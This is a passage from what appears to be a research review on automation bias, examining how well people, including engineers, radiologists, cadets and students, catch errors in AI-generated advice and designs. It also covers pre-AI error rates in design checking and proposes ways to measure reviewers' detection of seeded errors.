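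The trial shows that this training did not remove the problem. The training may still have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to test that. Like the mammogram study, the trial compared faulty advice with good advice rather than with no advice. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors.

Language models could also cause more automation bias than older tools, because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A test would need to present the same wrong answer once in confident prose and once as a bare number.

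### Checking extracted values

Much design checking is simpler than diagnosis, since the checker compares a value with a table or a rule. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of checking with 2,784 people from an online research platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, and they scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

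In one version of the task, participants who rejected a value also had to type in the right one. This small extra effort led them to reject fewer values and miss more of the wrong ones. But their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct values. When Beck and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but participants still made fewer corrections.

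A road agency would face the same trade-off if its comment form required a corrected value with every objection. The requirement would probably reduce both false alarms and valid objections. But a false alarm may take the designer an hour to check, while a missed error can do far more harm, so even if reviewers were equally accurate with and without the requirement, the two forms would not be equally good.

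The kind of error affected how often people caught it much more than the effort of correcting it did. People caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the definitions in the instructions to detect. One correct value depended on the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

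The mistakes of design software differ in a similar way. A reviewer can find a radius taken from the wrong banking column by checking the table, but must understand sight distance to find the fault in the bend with the barrier. Engineers should do better than 31% on rules they use every week, since these participants had learned theirs minutes earlier. But errors that take understanding to find will probably still be the harder ones.

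A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. This does not prove that scepticism made them better checkers, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The task also suited sceptics, because more than half of the scored values were wrong. In a road design with 196 correct values out of 200, a reviewer equally ready to object would raise mostly false alarms.

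Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus did not clearly improve their accuracy. Whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong also made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people fix their trust in a tool at the start, though three tables are very little experience compared with months of using the same optimiser.

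### Cadets, specialists and the value of expertise

Training for a job in which mistakes kill people might make someone harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was wrong about half the time, and they could change their answer.

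In the easier trials, where the aircraft's features gave enough information to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates from the study's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. They surveyed the cadets in 2025 and compared them with answers collected from the public in 2022, before most people had used a chat model. The public also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained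 after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The cadets also responded to information about how well their adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. This suggests that a tool's test record can influence trained users, at least when they are told about it.

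Some evidence suggests that very experienced specialists resist bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. For scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

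That result contrasts with the mammogram study, where experience reduced the bias but left a large effect. But the aneurysm study was small, with probably three readers in each group. Its readers also had to reject a false alarm at a marked spot, where an expert can look closely and see a normal variation. A reader choosing the right category for a whole mammogram has less to check.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of AI that helps people analyse data. The results conflicted on whether experts in the subject showed automation bias, even among studies of systems that suggest a single answer for a person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche consider the lack of tests with the intended users one of the field's main problems.

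Experts may also lose more accuracy when a tool misses things. Older mammography software marked suspicious spots for radiologists to examine, much as an AI checker marks possible faults on a road plan. Roy and colleagues summarise a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which this software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. The strongest readers found more cancers without the software, so they had more correct answers to lose. A road agency should therefore not assume that its best reviewer will still find faults when the checker lists none.

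Some of the harm in all these experiments may have little to do with automation. Gaube and colleagues, whose work Roy and colleagues also describe, gave clinicians wrong advice and varied only whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The clinicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. At West Point, the cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not significant. If this holds for engineers, most of the missed errors in the three-group experiment proposed earlier would come from starting with someone else's draft, and few from the draft being labelled as software output. Reviewers would then need as much protection from a respected colleague's wrong answers as from a program's.

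### Good advice that people do not use

People can also use a tool badly without being biased towards it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to a language model did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with only conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians with access therefore gained little from a more accurate tool, either because they discounted its answers or because they did not ask it the right questions.

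Kahn and colleagues report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but many of the cadets' "rejections" were trials in which their first answer was already right and they had nothing to change. The rate is therefore not the even stronger evidence of neglect that it appears to be. The cadets had 516 easier trials with AI advice, so the advice was right in roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as rejections. Even if the cadets had only guessed at every aircraft, correct advice would have differed from their first answer only about 129 times. They must therefore have already been right in at least 100 of the "rejections", or about 170 if they did as well as in practice.

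In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors in one, three or five of ten demonstrations. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 among people who saw one faulty demonstration, $0.24 among those who saw three and $0.21 among those who saw five.

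At the success rates in the demonstrations, a chance to use the tool was worth about 45 cents when it failed 10% of the time and 25 cents when it failed half the time. People bid far too little for the best tool and nearly the right amount for the worst one. Some of this caution was reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions and might have expected to do worse than the demonstrator. Still, their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. Road reviewers who responded in this way would undervalue a good optimiser and increase their checking too little when it got worse.

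Bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. These participants inferred little from easy errors about how the program would perform on hard diagrams, whereas an engineer might expect a program that mislabels a simple straight to fail on a complicated junction as well.

AI advice can help reviewers considerably when they use it well. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports on ten radiology residents who rated mammograms alone and then again after seeing an AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, and the share of suspicious cases they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Their ratings were compared with expert opinion rather than confirmed cancers, and looking at the images twice may account for part of the gain. But keeping AI away from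 reviewers would lose whatever part of the gain came from the advice.

### When errors become rare

As design software improves, reviewers will see fewer errors, which can make them worse at finding those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

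The number of errors left after review is

*errors left* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of items in the design, *p* is the share that are wrong and *d* is the detection rate. The table applies this to a design with 200 items. The rates are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Share of items wrong | Errors in the design | Detection rate | Errors left | Items reviewed per error found |
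|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 80% | 4 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 5 | 40 |
| 2% | 4 | 40% | 2.4 | 125 |

Very good software can produce a better road design than poor software, even when it is checked less carefully. From the first row to the last, the number of errors left in the finished design falls from 4 to 2.4, although the reviewer's chance of missing each error rises from 20% to 60%. The software in the last row makes only four errors before review, so even a reviewer who caught none of them would leave no more errors than the careful reviewer in the first row.

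The middle row is the worst of the three. The software makes half as many errors as before, but the reviewer has become so much less careful that more errors remain in the final design. To leave no more than 4 errors at this stage, the reviewer would have to catch at least 60% of them. An agency that measured only the software's accuracy would see an improvement and might reduce review time just when it was most needed.

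The last column helps to explain why attention falls. A reviewer finds an error after about 12 items in the first case and after 125 in the last, so an hour of work finds about a tenth as many errors. This would be tolerable if all errors were equally serious, but the formula counts a misspelt street name and a hidden junction as one error each. If the software stops making trivial mistakes first, a larger share of the remaining errors will be dangerous.

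Most experiments provide little evidence about people in the last row because the AI in them is often wrong. It was wrong in 30% of the scored mammograms, in about half of the faulty group's cases in Pakistan and in more than half of Beck and colleagues' scored tables. Researchers choose such high rates because at 2%, a radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people miss an error after months without seeing one.

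### Reviews that last for days or months

Unlike a pilot responding to an engine alarm, a road reviewer can put the file down, ask a colleague and return to the survey. Reviewers also leave written comments that someone else can challenge. These conditions should weaken automation bias if haste causes much of it.

Stein considers this possibility for nuclear regulation, where the review of one technical document can take months. He accepts that time, written reasons and several layers of review help, but argues that slow work brings other dangers. Reviewers get used to a reliable tool over months or years, and leave dense documents to it because reading them in full is tiring. They lose skills they no longer practise, and each person may assume that someone else has checked the output.

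Stein argues from experience in aviation, medicine and the military, and presents no new data. For example, he points to two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which crews of the Patriot missile system trusted its wrong classification of friendly aircraft and killed three people. A later analysis blamed training and organisational culture as well as the crews. That supports Stein's point that organisations can teach people to rely on a machine, but the crews had very little time to decide, so the incidents are weaker evidence about a review that takes months. Nobody has shown experimentally whether the gradual loss of vigilance he describes happens in regulatory offices, or how quickly.

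Some evidence comes from ordinary professional work. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues of the older mammography software in use across a large population. The probability that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Differences between clinics or patients could explain part of that gap, but the result suggests that professional responsibility does not eliminate such problems.

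For road review, the direction of the laboratory results is more useful than their size. Wrong advice misled people in nearly every group, including people who knew the task well, although false alarms did not sway the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study. A wrong alignment from an optimiser will probably mislead some engineers too. The 54.5% of errors that very experienced radiologists missed is not a sound estimate for engineers, who have more time and can recalculate a radius. Beck and colleagues' task is probably the nearest to routine checking, but its participants were not engineers and spent about a minute on each table.

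The value of several reviewers depends on how independently they work. Suppose three people each have a 50% chance of catching an error. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they all rely on the same AI summary, that chance could be as high as 50%, in which case the second and third reviewers would catch nothing the first missed. Where each reviewer covers a different specialism, as on a Texas schematic, an error that doesn't clearly belong to any one specialism may be properly checked by only one person, or by no one.

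## Studies of engineers working with AI

A limited search found no trial in which licensed civil or road engineers checked AI-generated designs containing seeded errors, though one may exist. Such a trial would be the most useful evidence on road reviewers. The closest experiments mostly used students, or measured something other than missed errors. Interviews with practising engineers record what they say about checking, but the interviewers did not observe any checking.

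### Choosing between designs with AI advice

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked 90 people to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets 30 times. All had taken a university course in structural or solid mechanics, but most were students and only five were working professionals. They could rotate each bracket on screen, see how it bent under load and compare the brackets' mass and maximum displacement. The 57 of them who took part in a second experiment also saw how long each bracket would take to make.

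A simulated AI model recommended one bracket in each pair. It picked the better bracket in 15 pairs and the worse one in 6. In the other 9, the brackets ranked equally and the recommendation was arbitrary.

A participant who followed every AI recommendation would have been right in 71% of the pairs that had a better bracket. The typical participant was right in about 76%, so their own judgement added only about five percentage points. With two measures to weigh, the typical participant rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations but accepted only 73% of the right ones. With three measures, participants were about as likely to reject a right recommendation as to accept a wrong one. Half of the second group also saw an example of a similar bracket that the model would have recommended, but this explanation had no detectable effect on their choices.

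The "better" bracket was better only under a particular ranking. Nandy and colleagues took 381 brackets from a public design contest and put a bracket in the top set if every other bracket that beat it on one measure was worse on another. They removed that set, found the best of the remainder in the same way, and repeated the process. A bracket in the top set can still bend more than one several sets below it. Participants often rejected a correct recommendation when the recommended bracket was lighter but bent more. An engineer may have good reason to put stiffness before weight, so some of the apparent neglect of good advice may be disagreement about priorities. The same applies to a road reviewer who turns down an optimiser's cheapest profile for a gentler one, though there is much less room for disagreement about a hidden junction.

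The equal pairs resemble the choice a planner faces when an optimiser returns several routes of similar merit. With two measures, the typical participant chose the recommended bracket 78% of the time, although the recommendation carried no information. With three, the figure was about 45%, no different from chance. The extra measure may have made people rely more on their own priorities, but the experiments also used different people and partly different brackets. They took place in August 2021 and November 2023, before and after chat models became popular. If the first result holds for roads, planners could choose one of twenty near-equal routes because it is labelled "recommended".

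Nandy and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on design. Chong and colleagues found that engineering designers began with high confidence in an AI agent, which fell quickly when the agent was right 20% of the time and held steady when it was right 80% of the time. Song and colleagues found that AI help improved the drone designs of both self-described experts and non-experts. Zhang and colleagues found that AI help appeared to hurt the best teams in a truss-design task. This resembles the result for the mammography software, which hurt the strongest readers the most.

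Professionals might do better than students on work they know. Ziadeh and Knoche identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine studies recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that suited their work.

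This pattern is encouraging for road review, but experts differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, and the comparison can't separate their effects. If motivation provides most of the protection, a knowledgeable reviewer with many schematics to clear on a short deadline may have little protection. The mammogram study is also a counterexample, because wrong suggestions misled specialist radiologists reading the kind of image they read at work.

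### Bridge inspectors, street designers and software testers

Bridge inspection is closer to road engineering than work on jet-engine brackets is. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) simulated a drone inspection with and without an AI assistant that was 80% accurate. They recorded participants' behaviour and biometric data, including where they looked. Vigilance, mental effort, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning could all influence performance. They also identified scanning patterns associated with a higher chance of missing critical information in each condition.

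A similar study of road reviewers could record which sheets they open and for how long. A reviewer who never opens the typical section cannot know how close the barrier stands to the lane on the bend described earlier. The record would expose some missed checks without relying on reviewers to admit them, but it would not show when a reviewer saw the barrier offset and failed to connect it with the curve radius.

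The study participants who most resemble road designers tested StreetDesignAI, a tool for designing cyclist-friendly streets. It places proposed designs over real street-view images and uses language models to comment on them from the viewpoints of different cyclists. According to the University of Florida's *Engineer develops innovative approach to designing safer streets for cyclists* (2026), the 26 transportation professionals who compared it with a general chatbot reported being significantly more satisfied with their design work when using StreetDesignAI, and they markedly preferred it.

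Those results don't show whether the professionals noticed errors. A designer could be very satisfied with a street where the simulated cyclists feel safe but the cycle lane is half a metre too narrow. A tool that raises fewer objections might even get higher satisfaction ratings. To measure error detection, the researchers would need to plant errors in the designs or in the simulated cyclists' comments. They would also need a group working without AI, because comparing StreetDesignAI with a chatbot shows only which AI tool people prefer.

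Software testers face a similar problem to design reviewers, because AI agents can now write tests, run them and summarise the results. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, proposes a way to study how testers rely on such agents. The paper is conceptual and has no participants, so it does not measure how often testers accept bad tests. It lists twelve ways testers could rely too much on an agent, several of which also apply to road design. The road examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Enoiu.

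| What the person accepts too readily | In software testing | On a road design |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent's choice of what to test | An AI checker's list of checks, which leaves out sight distance |
| The expected result | The agent's statement of the correct output | A minimum radius supplied by the same agent that drew the curve |
| A regenerated version | New tests that may have lost the purpose of the old ones | A revised alignment that may have undone last month's corrections |
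| Silence | The assumption that the agent will ask for help when it needs it | The assumption that the agent would have mentioned missing survey data |

Enoiu also describes an agent that tests inputs one at a time and reports no failures, but misses a fault that occurs only when inputs are combined. The bend behind the barrier has this kind of fault, because each of its dimensions can pass when checked separately.

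### What engineers say they check

The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the main American association of engineering firms, interviewed 21 leaders for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They were engineering executives, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, AI consultants, licensing officials, and specialists in law and insurance. The institute chose them for their experience and says the interviews do not measure how common any view is.

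Nearly all participants acknowledged that AI makes technical mistakes, but very few saw this as the profession's greatest concern. They regarded review by engineers as the main safeguard. One infrastructure owner did not care whether a firm used AI as long as the answer was right. Another thought the greatest long-term risk was that professionals would lose the expertise they need to recognise wrong answers. The institute recommends that firms require human review of AI-generated work before it influences project decisions, and that they update their quality procedures to cover it.

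These answers show what leaders think good practice is, but they are weak evidence of what engineers do when a schematic is due. An executive may not know whether the firm's engineers approve work they haven't read, and is unlikely to tell a researcher that they do. The institute found more confidence in AI at organisations with experienced engineers, good data and established quality procedures. That confidence may be justified, but the interviews cannot show whether the procedures catch errors or only produce signed checklists.

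In *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes used interviews, surveys and journals to study 17 American civil engineers with up to ten years of experience, some of them in traffic and transportation. One said that their organisation discouraged AI because people tended to accept its output without double-checking it. Another preferred to do the work by hand because reviewing the AI's version took just as long. Several worried about overreliance, but those quoted on the subject described it as a danger in other people, so self-reports would probably understate it.

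As the complaint about review time suggests, checking a design can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to draw up a profile by hand and AI produces one in an hour. If the engineer then needs nine hours to check it properly, the firm saves no time. If the firm has already promised the client a saving of six hours, the engineer has three hours for the check, whether or not that is enough. This pressure affects independent checks most because they repeat much of the work that the firm bought the software to avoid.

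A search found no reliable figure for how many practising civil engineers use AI for design, though ASCE (2026) says that engineers are turning to it more often. The organisations in Volpe and colleagues' study ranged from one with an AI committee to one that blocked ChatGPT on its laptops. The 74% in CoLab's *74% of Engineering Leaders Say AI Already Outperforms Humans* refers to basic design checks. CoLab sells software that checks drawings, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The survey also measured leaders' opinions of AI, not the number of errors that AI or people found.

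### What students accepted

Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) came closer to recording behaviour in *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, a study of 194 engineering students at two American universities in autumn 2025. Before the exercise, 56% said they had not used generative AI for technical analysis or design in their engineering classes. The students solved a set of problems by hand and, about a week later, solved the same problems using only generative AI, prompting it until they believed the answer was right. They then explained how they had decided to stop.

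Among second-year students, 40% stopped because they trusted the answer. In the fourth-year design course, which had only 22 participants, 27% (about six people) stopped for that reason, 46% (about ten) checked the answer by hand, and 27% (about six) relied on logic or judgement.

Trusting the AI often led students to a correct answer. They correctly calculated the moment of inertia of a cross-section, a measure of how its shape resists bending, only 20 to 29% of the time by hand but more than half the time with AI. A student who always preferred the handwritten answer would therefore make the results worse. A disagreement between the two answers is still a reason to look again, but checking by hand does little to protect a design if the checker usually gets the calculation wrong.

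One result from the design course suggests that students can overstate their own checking. With AI, they got nearly 90% of answers right on most parts of a concrete-beam problem, but only 9% of them (about two of 22) found the right effective depth, the distance from the compressed face of the beam to the centre of the steel. The other 20 or so submitted a value that Swenty and colleagues marked wrong, although about 16 of the class had said that they relied on handwritten checks or judgement.

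Swenty and colleagues do not know why this happened, but suggest that the students may have made incorrect assumptions. The question could also have been unclear, so that reasonable answers were marked wrong. If the values were wrong, nearly all of the class missed the same error, although most said they had checked their work. The students earned only extra credit for the exercise, so an engineer who will seal the drawing should have a stronger reason to check. But the students had already solved the identical problem by hand, which a reviewer has rarely done.

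Solnosky (2026), in *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities*, describes two courses at Pennsylvania State University that covered steel design, one with 38 future structural engineers and the other with 60 students specialising in areas like lighting, mechanical systems and construction. In an exercise on structural analysis, the students did the calculations by hand and compared their results with the AI's. Solnosky traced none of their errors to AI, and no student relied on the AI alone when their own calculation disagreed with it.

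The students were less careful in an open-ended exercise on replacing part of a poorly performing floor. They asked AI for ideas and for lists of advantages and disadvantages, and some handed in points that were illogical or had nothing to do with the building. The students may have resisted wrong answers only when they had their own to compare. But the exercises also differed in other ways, and a wrong number is easier to recognise than an irrelevant argument. The lack of AI errors in the structural analysis may also be partly because the AI was right, since Solnosky classified 39% of the non-structural students' use of AI on one stress problem as blind copying, in part or in full.

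On many questions about AI's abilities, more than half of the students' responses expressed distrust, and most students strongly agreed that they could resist its influence. Solnosky nevertheless concluded that both groups trusted AI's results more than a professional engineer should. Neither group consistently considered which edition of a building code the AI had used. Practising engineers may be more consistent, but these results are a reason to doubt that an engineer who claims to be sceptical of AI will check the current standard.

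### Losing the ability to check

Two recent articles by engineers support the infrastructure owner who feared a loss of expertise. Rustell (2026) argues in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, written for the Institution of Civil Engineers, the British professional body, that engineers learn judgement by checking calculations, reviewing drawings and writing specifications while an experienced colleague explains the reasons. If AI takes over that work, young engineers may never learn what a sound design looks like. Rustell thinks that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to find a subtle error in an AI-generated one. He runs a company that develops AI for engineers, so he is not arguing against its use.

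In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, published in STRUCTURE magazine, Prevatt (2026) argues that engineers develop judgement by following projects over many years and seeing how designs perform. When a firm divides the work into small tasks and hands them to software or outside staff, it keeps the drawings and calculations, but its engineers stop gaining that experience. Each project may still look adequate, and Prevatt expects the loss to become visible only across many projects and years. He believes that codes, software and worries about liability had started to narrow engineers' judgement before AI arrived.

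The two articles have different implications for senior reviewers. Rustell says that engineers need to have done the work at some point, even if they no longer do it daily. On that view, a reviewer who has drawn a hundred profiles can stop drawing them and still review well, and the danger lies with the graduates who will replace her. Prevatt also worries most about young engineers, but his account makes judgement depend on continued practice, so the senior reviewer could lose hers as well. Both views support protecting graduates' training, but Prevatt's also supports having senior reviewers design something by hand from time to time.

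Neither article presents data on engineers' skills. Prevatt's main example is housing in tornado country. After a tornado hit Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers worked out how to build houses that resist extreme winds better, but model building codes and ordinary construction have still not systematically adopted their methods. The example shows that useful knowledge can fail to reach practice for half a century, but because the researchers had that knowledge all along, it isn't evidence that engineers lost an ability they once had.

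Engineers have also given up manual skills before without obvious harm. Prevatt reports that senior colleagues see AI as another tool, like the slide rule and finite-element software before it. An engineer who has not calculated an earthwork volume by hand for twenty years can still notice that a total is ten times too large. But unlike a calculator, a language-model agent may set the design speed and position the barrier. The disagreement is therefore about which abilities a reviewer needs. Reviewers can probably forget arithmetic safely, but knowing that a curve's radius, a barrier's offset and its height must be considered together may be harder to retain unless they occasionally lay out a bend themselves.

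The student studies offer limited support for the view that practice builds the ability to check. Swenty and colleagues found that fourth-year students relied less on trust than second-year students did. But the two groups were different people taking different courses and solving different problems, and a design course may itself teach students to check.

Solnosky's results hint that knowledge can also fade. The future structural engineers scored about ten percentage points lower than the other students on two of the three analysis problems. Solnosky thinks a likely reason is that the other course held a review session beforehand, and suggests that the structural students may have paid less attention because they thought they already knew the material. If he is right, a short refresher can matter more than specialism. He did not set out to test this, and the courses differed in too many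 ways for his results to confirm it.

Neither study can show that using AI weakens the ability to check. Swenty and colleagues compared different classes at one time. Solnosky surveyed students before and after a course, but asked about their attitudes to AI and their confidence in using it, and did not test whether they could find errors without it.

### What a study over time would have to measure

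A study of skill loss would have to test the same engineers repeatedly over several years, each time both with and without AI, on new designs of similar difficulty that contain seeded errors. Engineers who come to miss more errors only when using AI may have become complacent and could recover by paying closer attention. If they also miss more errors without AI, they have lost some of the underlying skill, which closer attention will not restore.

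Researchers would also need a comparison group that kept working by hand. Young engineers normally improve with experience, so AI could harm their training without making them worse than when they started. In a hypothetical example, graduates who work with AI find 50% of seeded errors in their first year and 55% in their fourth, while graduates who design by hand improve from 50% to 70%. A firm that tested only the AI users would report a gain of 5 percentage points without learning that they were 15 points behind the other group.

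The groups being compared would have to be alike at the start. Firms that adopt AI early may hire different people and win different projects, so comparing them with other firms could mislead. A large firm could instead choose at random which of its engineers continue to design some profiles by hand. It would also need to log what each engineer did, because some would use AI for profiles they were supposed to design by hand.

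The researchers should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error. An engineer could become better at catching inconsistent dimensions and worse at noticing an unstated constraint, and an average would hide both changes. The researchers should also count false alarms and record how long each review takes. Enoiu's proposed measures for software testers would be useful here, especially how often people accept incorrect claims, challenge the output, inspect the evidence and override the agent.

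The number of engineers depends on how many errors each of them has a chance to find. A rough formula for the size of each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*² + *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*) / *Δ*²

where *d* is the detection rate, *m* is the number of seeded errors that each engineer reviews, *σ* is the real spread in ability between engineers and *Δ* is the difference between the groups that the study should be able to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula treats all errors as equally hard to find and ignores the engineers' scores from earlier rounds, which would reduce the number needed.

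If engineers find about 60% of errors on average, with a spread of 10 points between engineers, detecting a 10-point difference between groups requires about 91 engineers per group when each reviews five errors, but about 35 when each reviews twenty. With five errors, one lucky find changes an engineer's score by 20 points, so the study needs many more engineers to average out the luck.

Putting all twenty errors in one design would save time but make the design unlike the output of good software, in which errors are rare. If each design has 200 items and 2% of them are wrong, twenty errors require five designs. Seventy engineers would then complete 350 reviews in each round, which would take 700 working days at two days per review. Repeating the round with AI and returning the following year would add to that total.

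## How design checking performed before AI: error studies and failure reports

Engineers missed errors in one another's designs before AI was used, so their reviews of AI-generated designs need to be compared with that baseline. Finding 60% of the errors in an AI-generated profile would be good if reviewers usually found 50% in a colleague's profile, but poor if they usually found 80%. Most of the measurements that could supply this baseline come from structural engineering, where researchers in Australia began counting designers' slips in the 1980s.

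### Slips and self-checking

Melchers divided design work into very small tasks and tested 423 engineering students on three of them: looking up a value in a table, doing a calculation and ranking numbers. In their review *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) report that Stewart later surveyed 25 such tasks and found an average error rate of 1.63%. At that rate, someone who writes 200 values into a preliminary design gets about three wrong. Checkers of human work have therefore always had to look for rare mistakes, so any loss of attention when errors are rare affects them too.

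Longer calculations go wrong more often. In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) puts the error rate at 1.28% per step, so a six-step calculation has about a 7.7% chance of error. He used these rates to simulate the design of a concrete beam many times. The simulated designer rechecked earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable, for example when the beam was less than half as deep as it should have been. The table gives the average number of errors in 100 designs.

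| Task | Errors before self-correction | Errors after self-correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 20.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a ranked table | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| All tasks | 28.5 | 7.6 | 73% |

A designer notices a misplaced decimal point because the resulting beam is absurd, but misses most values misread from the neighbouring cell of a table because the beam is still believable. Table look-ups caused 18% of the errors before designers corrected their own work and 46% of those that remained. An AI checker that reads the wrong column of a banking table makes the same kind of believable mistake.

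The simulation probably overstates how well self-checking works, because it compared the beam's depth with the right answer, which a real designer does not have. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, used data from real people. They had undergraduates reassess their own examination answers, and surveyed practising engineers about two ways of checking someone else's work: a detailed independent check and a quicker overview. Their models include the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. The results were preliminary, and they don't cleanly separate the effects of self-checking from those of checking by others, because the self-checking data came from students and the rest came from professionals.

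### What a second engineer adds

In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) simulated a designer whose superior also checks the work. Without checking, 78% of the simulated designs were error-free. Self-checking raised the share to 85%, and the superior's check raised it to 89%.

The superior's check made a difference of only four percentage points, but it removed nearly all the designs with far too little steel and cut the calculated probability of failure by a factor of about three to five. A check can therefore improve safety much more than the number of errors it finds would suggest. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error probabilities are quite subjective, so the results are useful only for comparing one way of working with another.

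Stewart and Melchers simulated the design of a steel rafter. According to *Error control in member design*, two separate checks were often enough to eliminate almost all failures due to human error, and checking improved reliability most when its efficiency, roughly the detection rate, was between 60% and 90%. That range comes from the simulation, not from observations in a design office.

Two checks work this well only if they are independent, which they are not if both checkers use the same wrong survey. Double-checking medicines in hospitals has a similar problem. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a research summary by the consultancy Human Reliability, distinguishes an independent double check from a primed one, in which the first person's information can lead the second to confirm it. It also cites a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, who found insufficient evidence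 that double checks led to fewer medication errors than single checks. An engineer who starts by opening the optimiser's finished alignment is doing a primed check, even if they work for another firm.

Time limits what any checker can find. Ren and colleagues describe an early model by Kupfer and Rackwitz in which detection depends exponentially on checking time. In its simplest form, the detection rate after time *t* is

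*d* = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

where *k* measures how quickly the checker finds errors. If one day's work finds half of them, two days find 75% and three days find about 88%. A firm that cuts a two-day check to one day therefore loses more than it would gain by adding a third. The formula assumes that the checker will eventually look at everything, which is untrue if the contract leaves something out.

More checking also costs money. *Optimization of structural design checking* recommends thorough self-checking and an overview check for the rafter, and adds an independent check only where failure would be catastrophic. For example, suppose an independent check costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a major failure from 0.5% to 0.1%. The check saves $80,000 on average if the failure would cost $20 million, but only $20,000 if it would cost $5 million, so it is worth buying only in the first case. An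 error in a road alignment is hard to classify as catastrophic or not, because it is unlikely to kill many people at once but may injure someone every few years for decades.

Engineers' accounts suggest that second checkers find many errors. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) drew on interviews with mostly experienced engineers. In 39 instances, one engineer had found a mistake in another's work. Of the 87 problems in the study, 14 were discovered only in the field, so engineers apparently caught about 84% earlier. The true rate must be lower if any errors went undiscovered, because nobody could describe those in an interview.

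### How far road safety auditors agree

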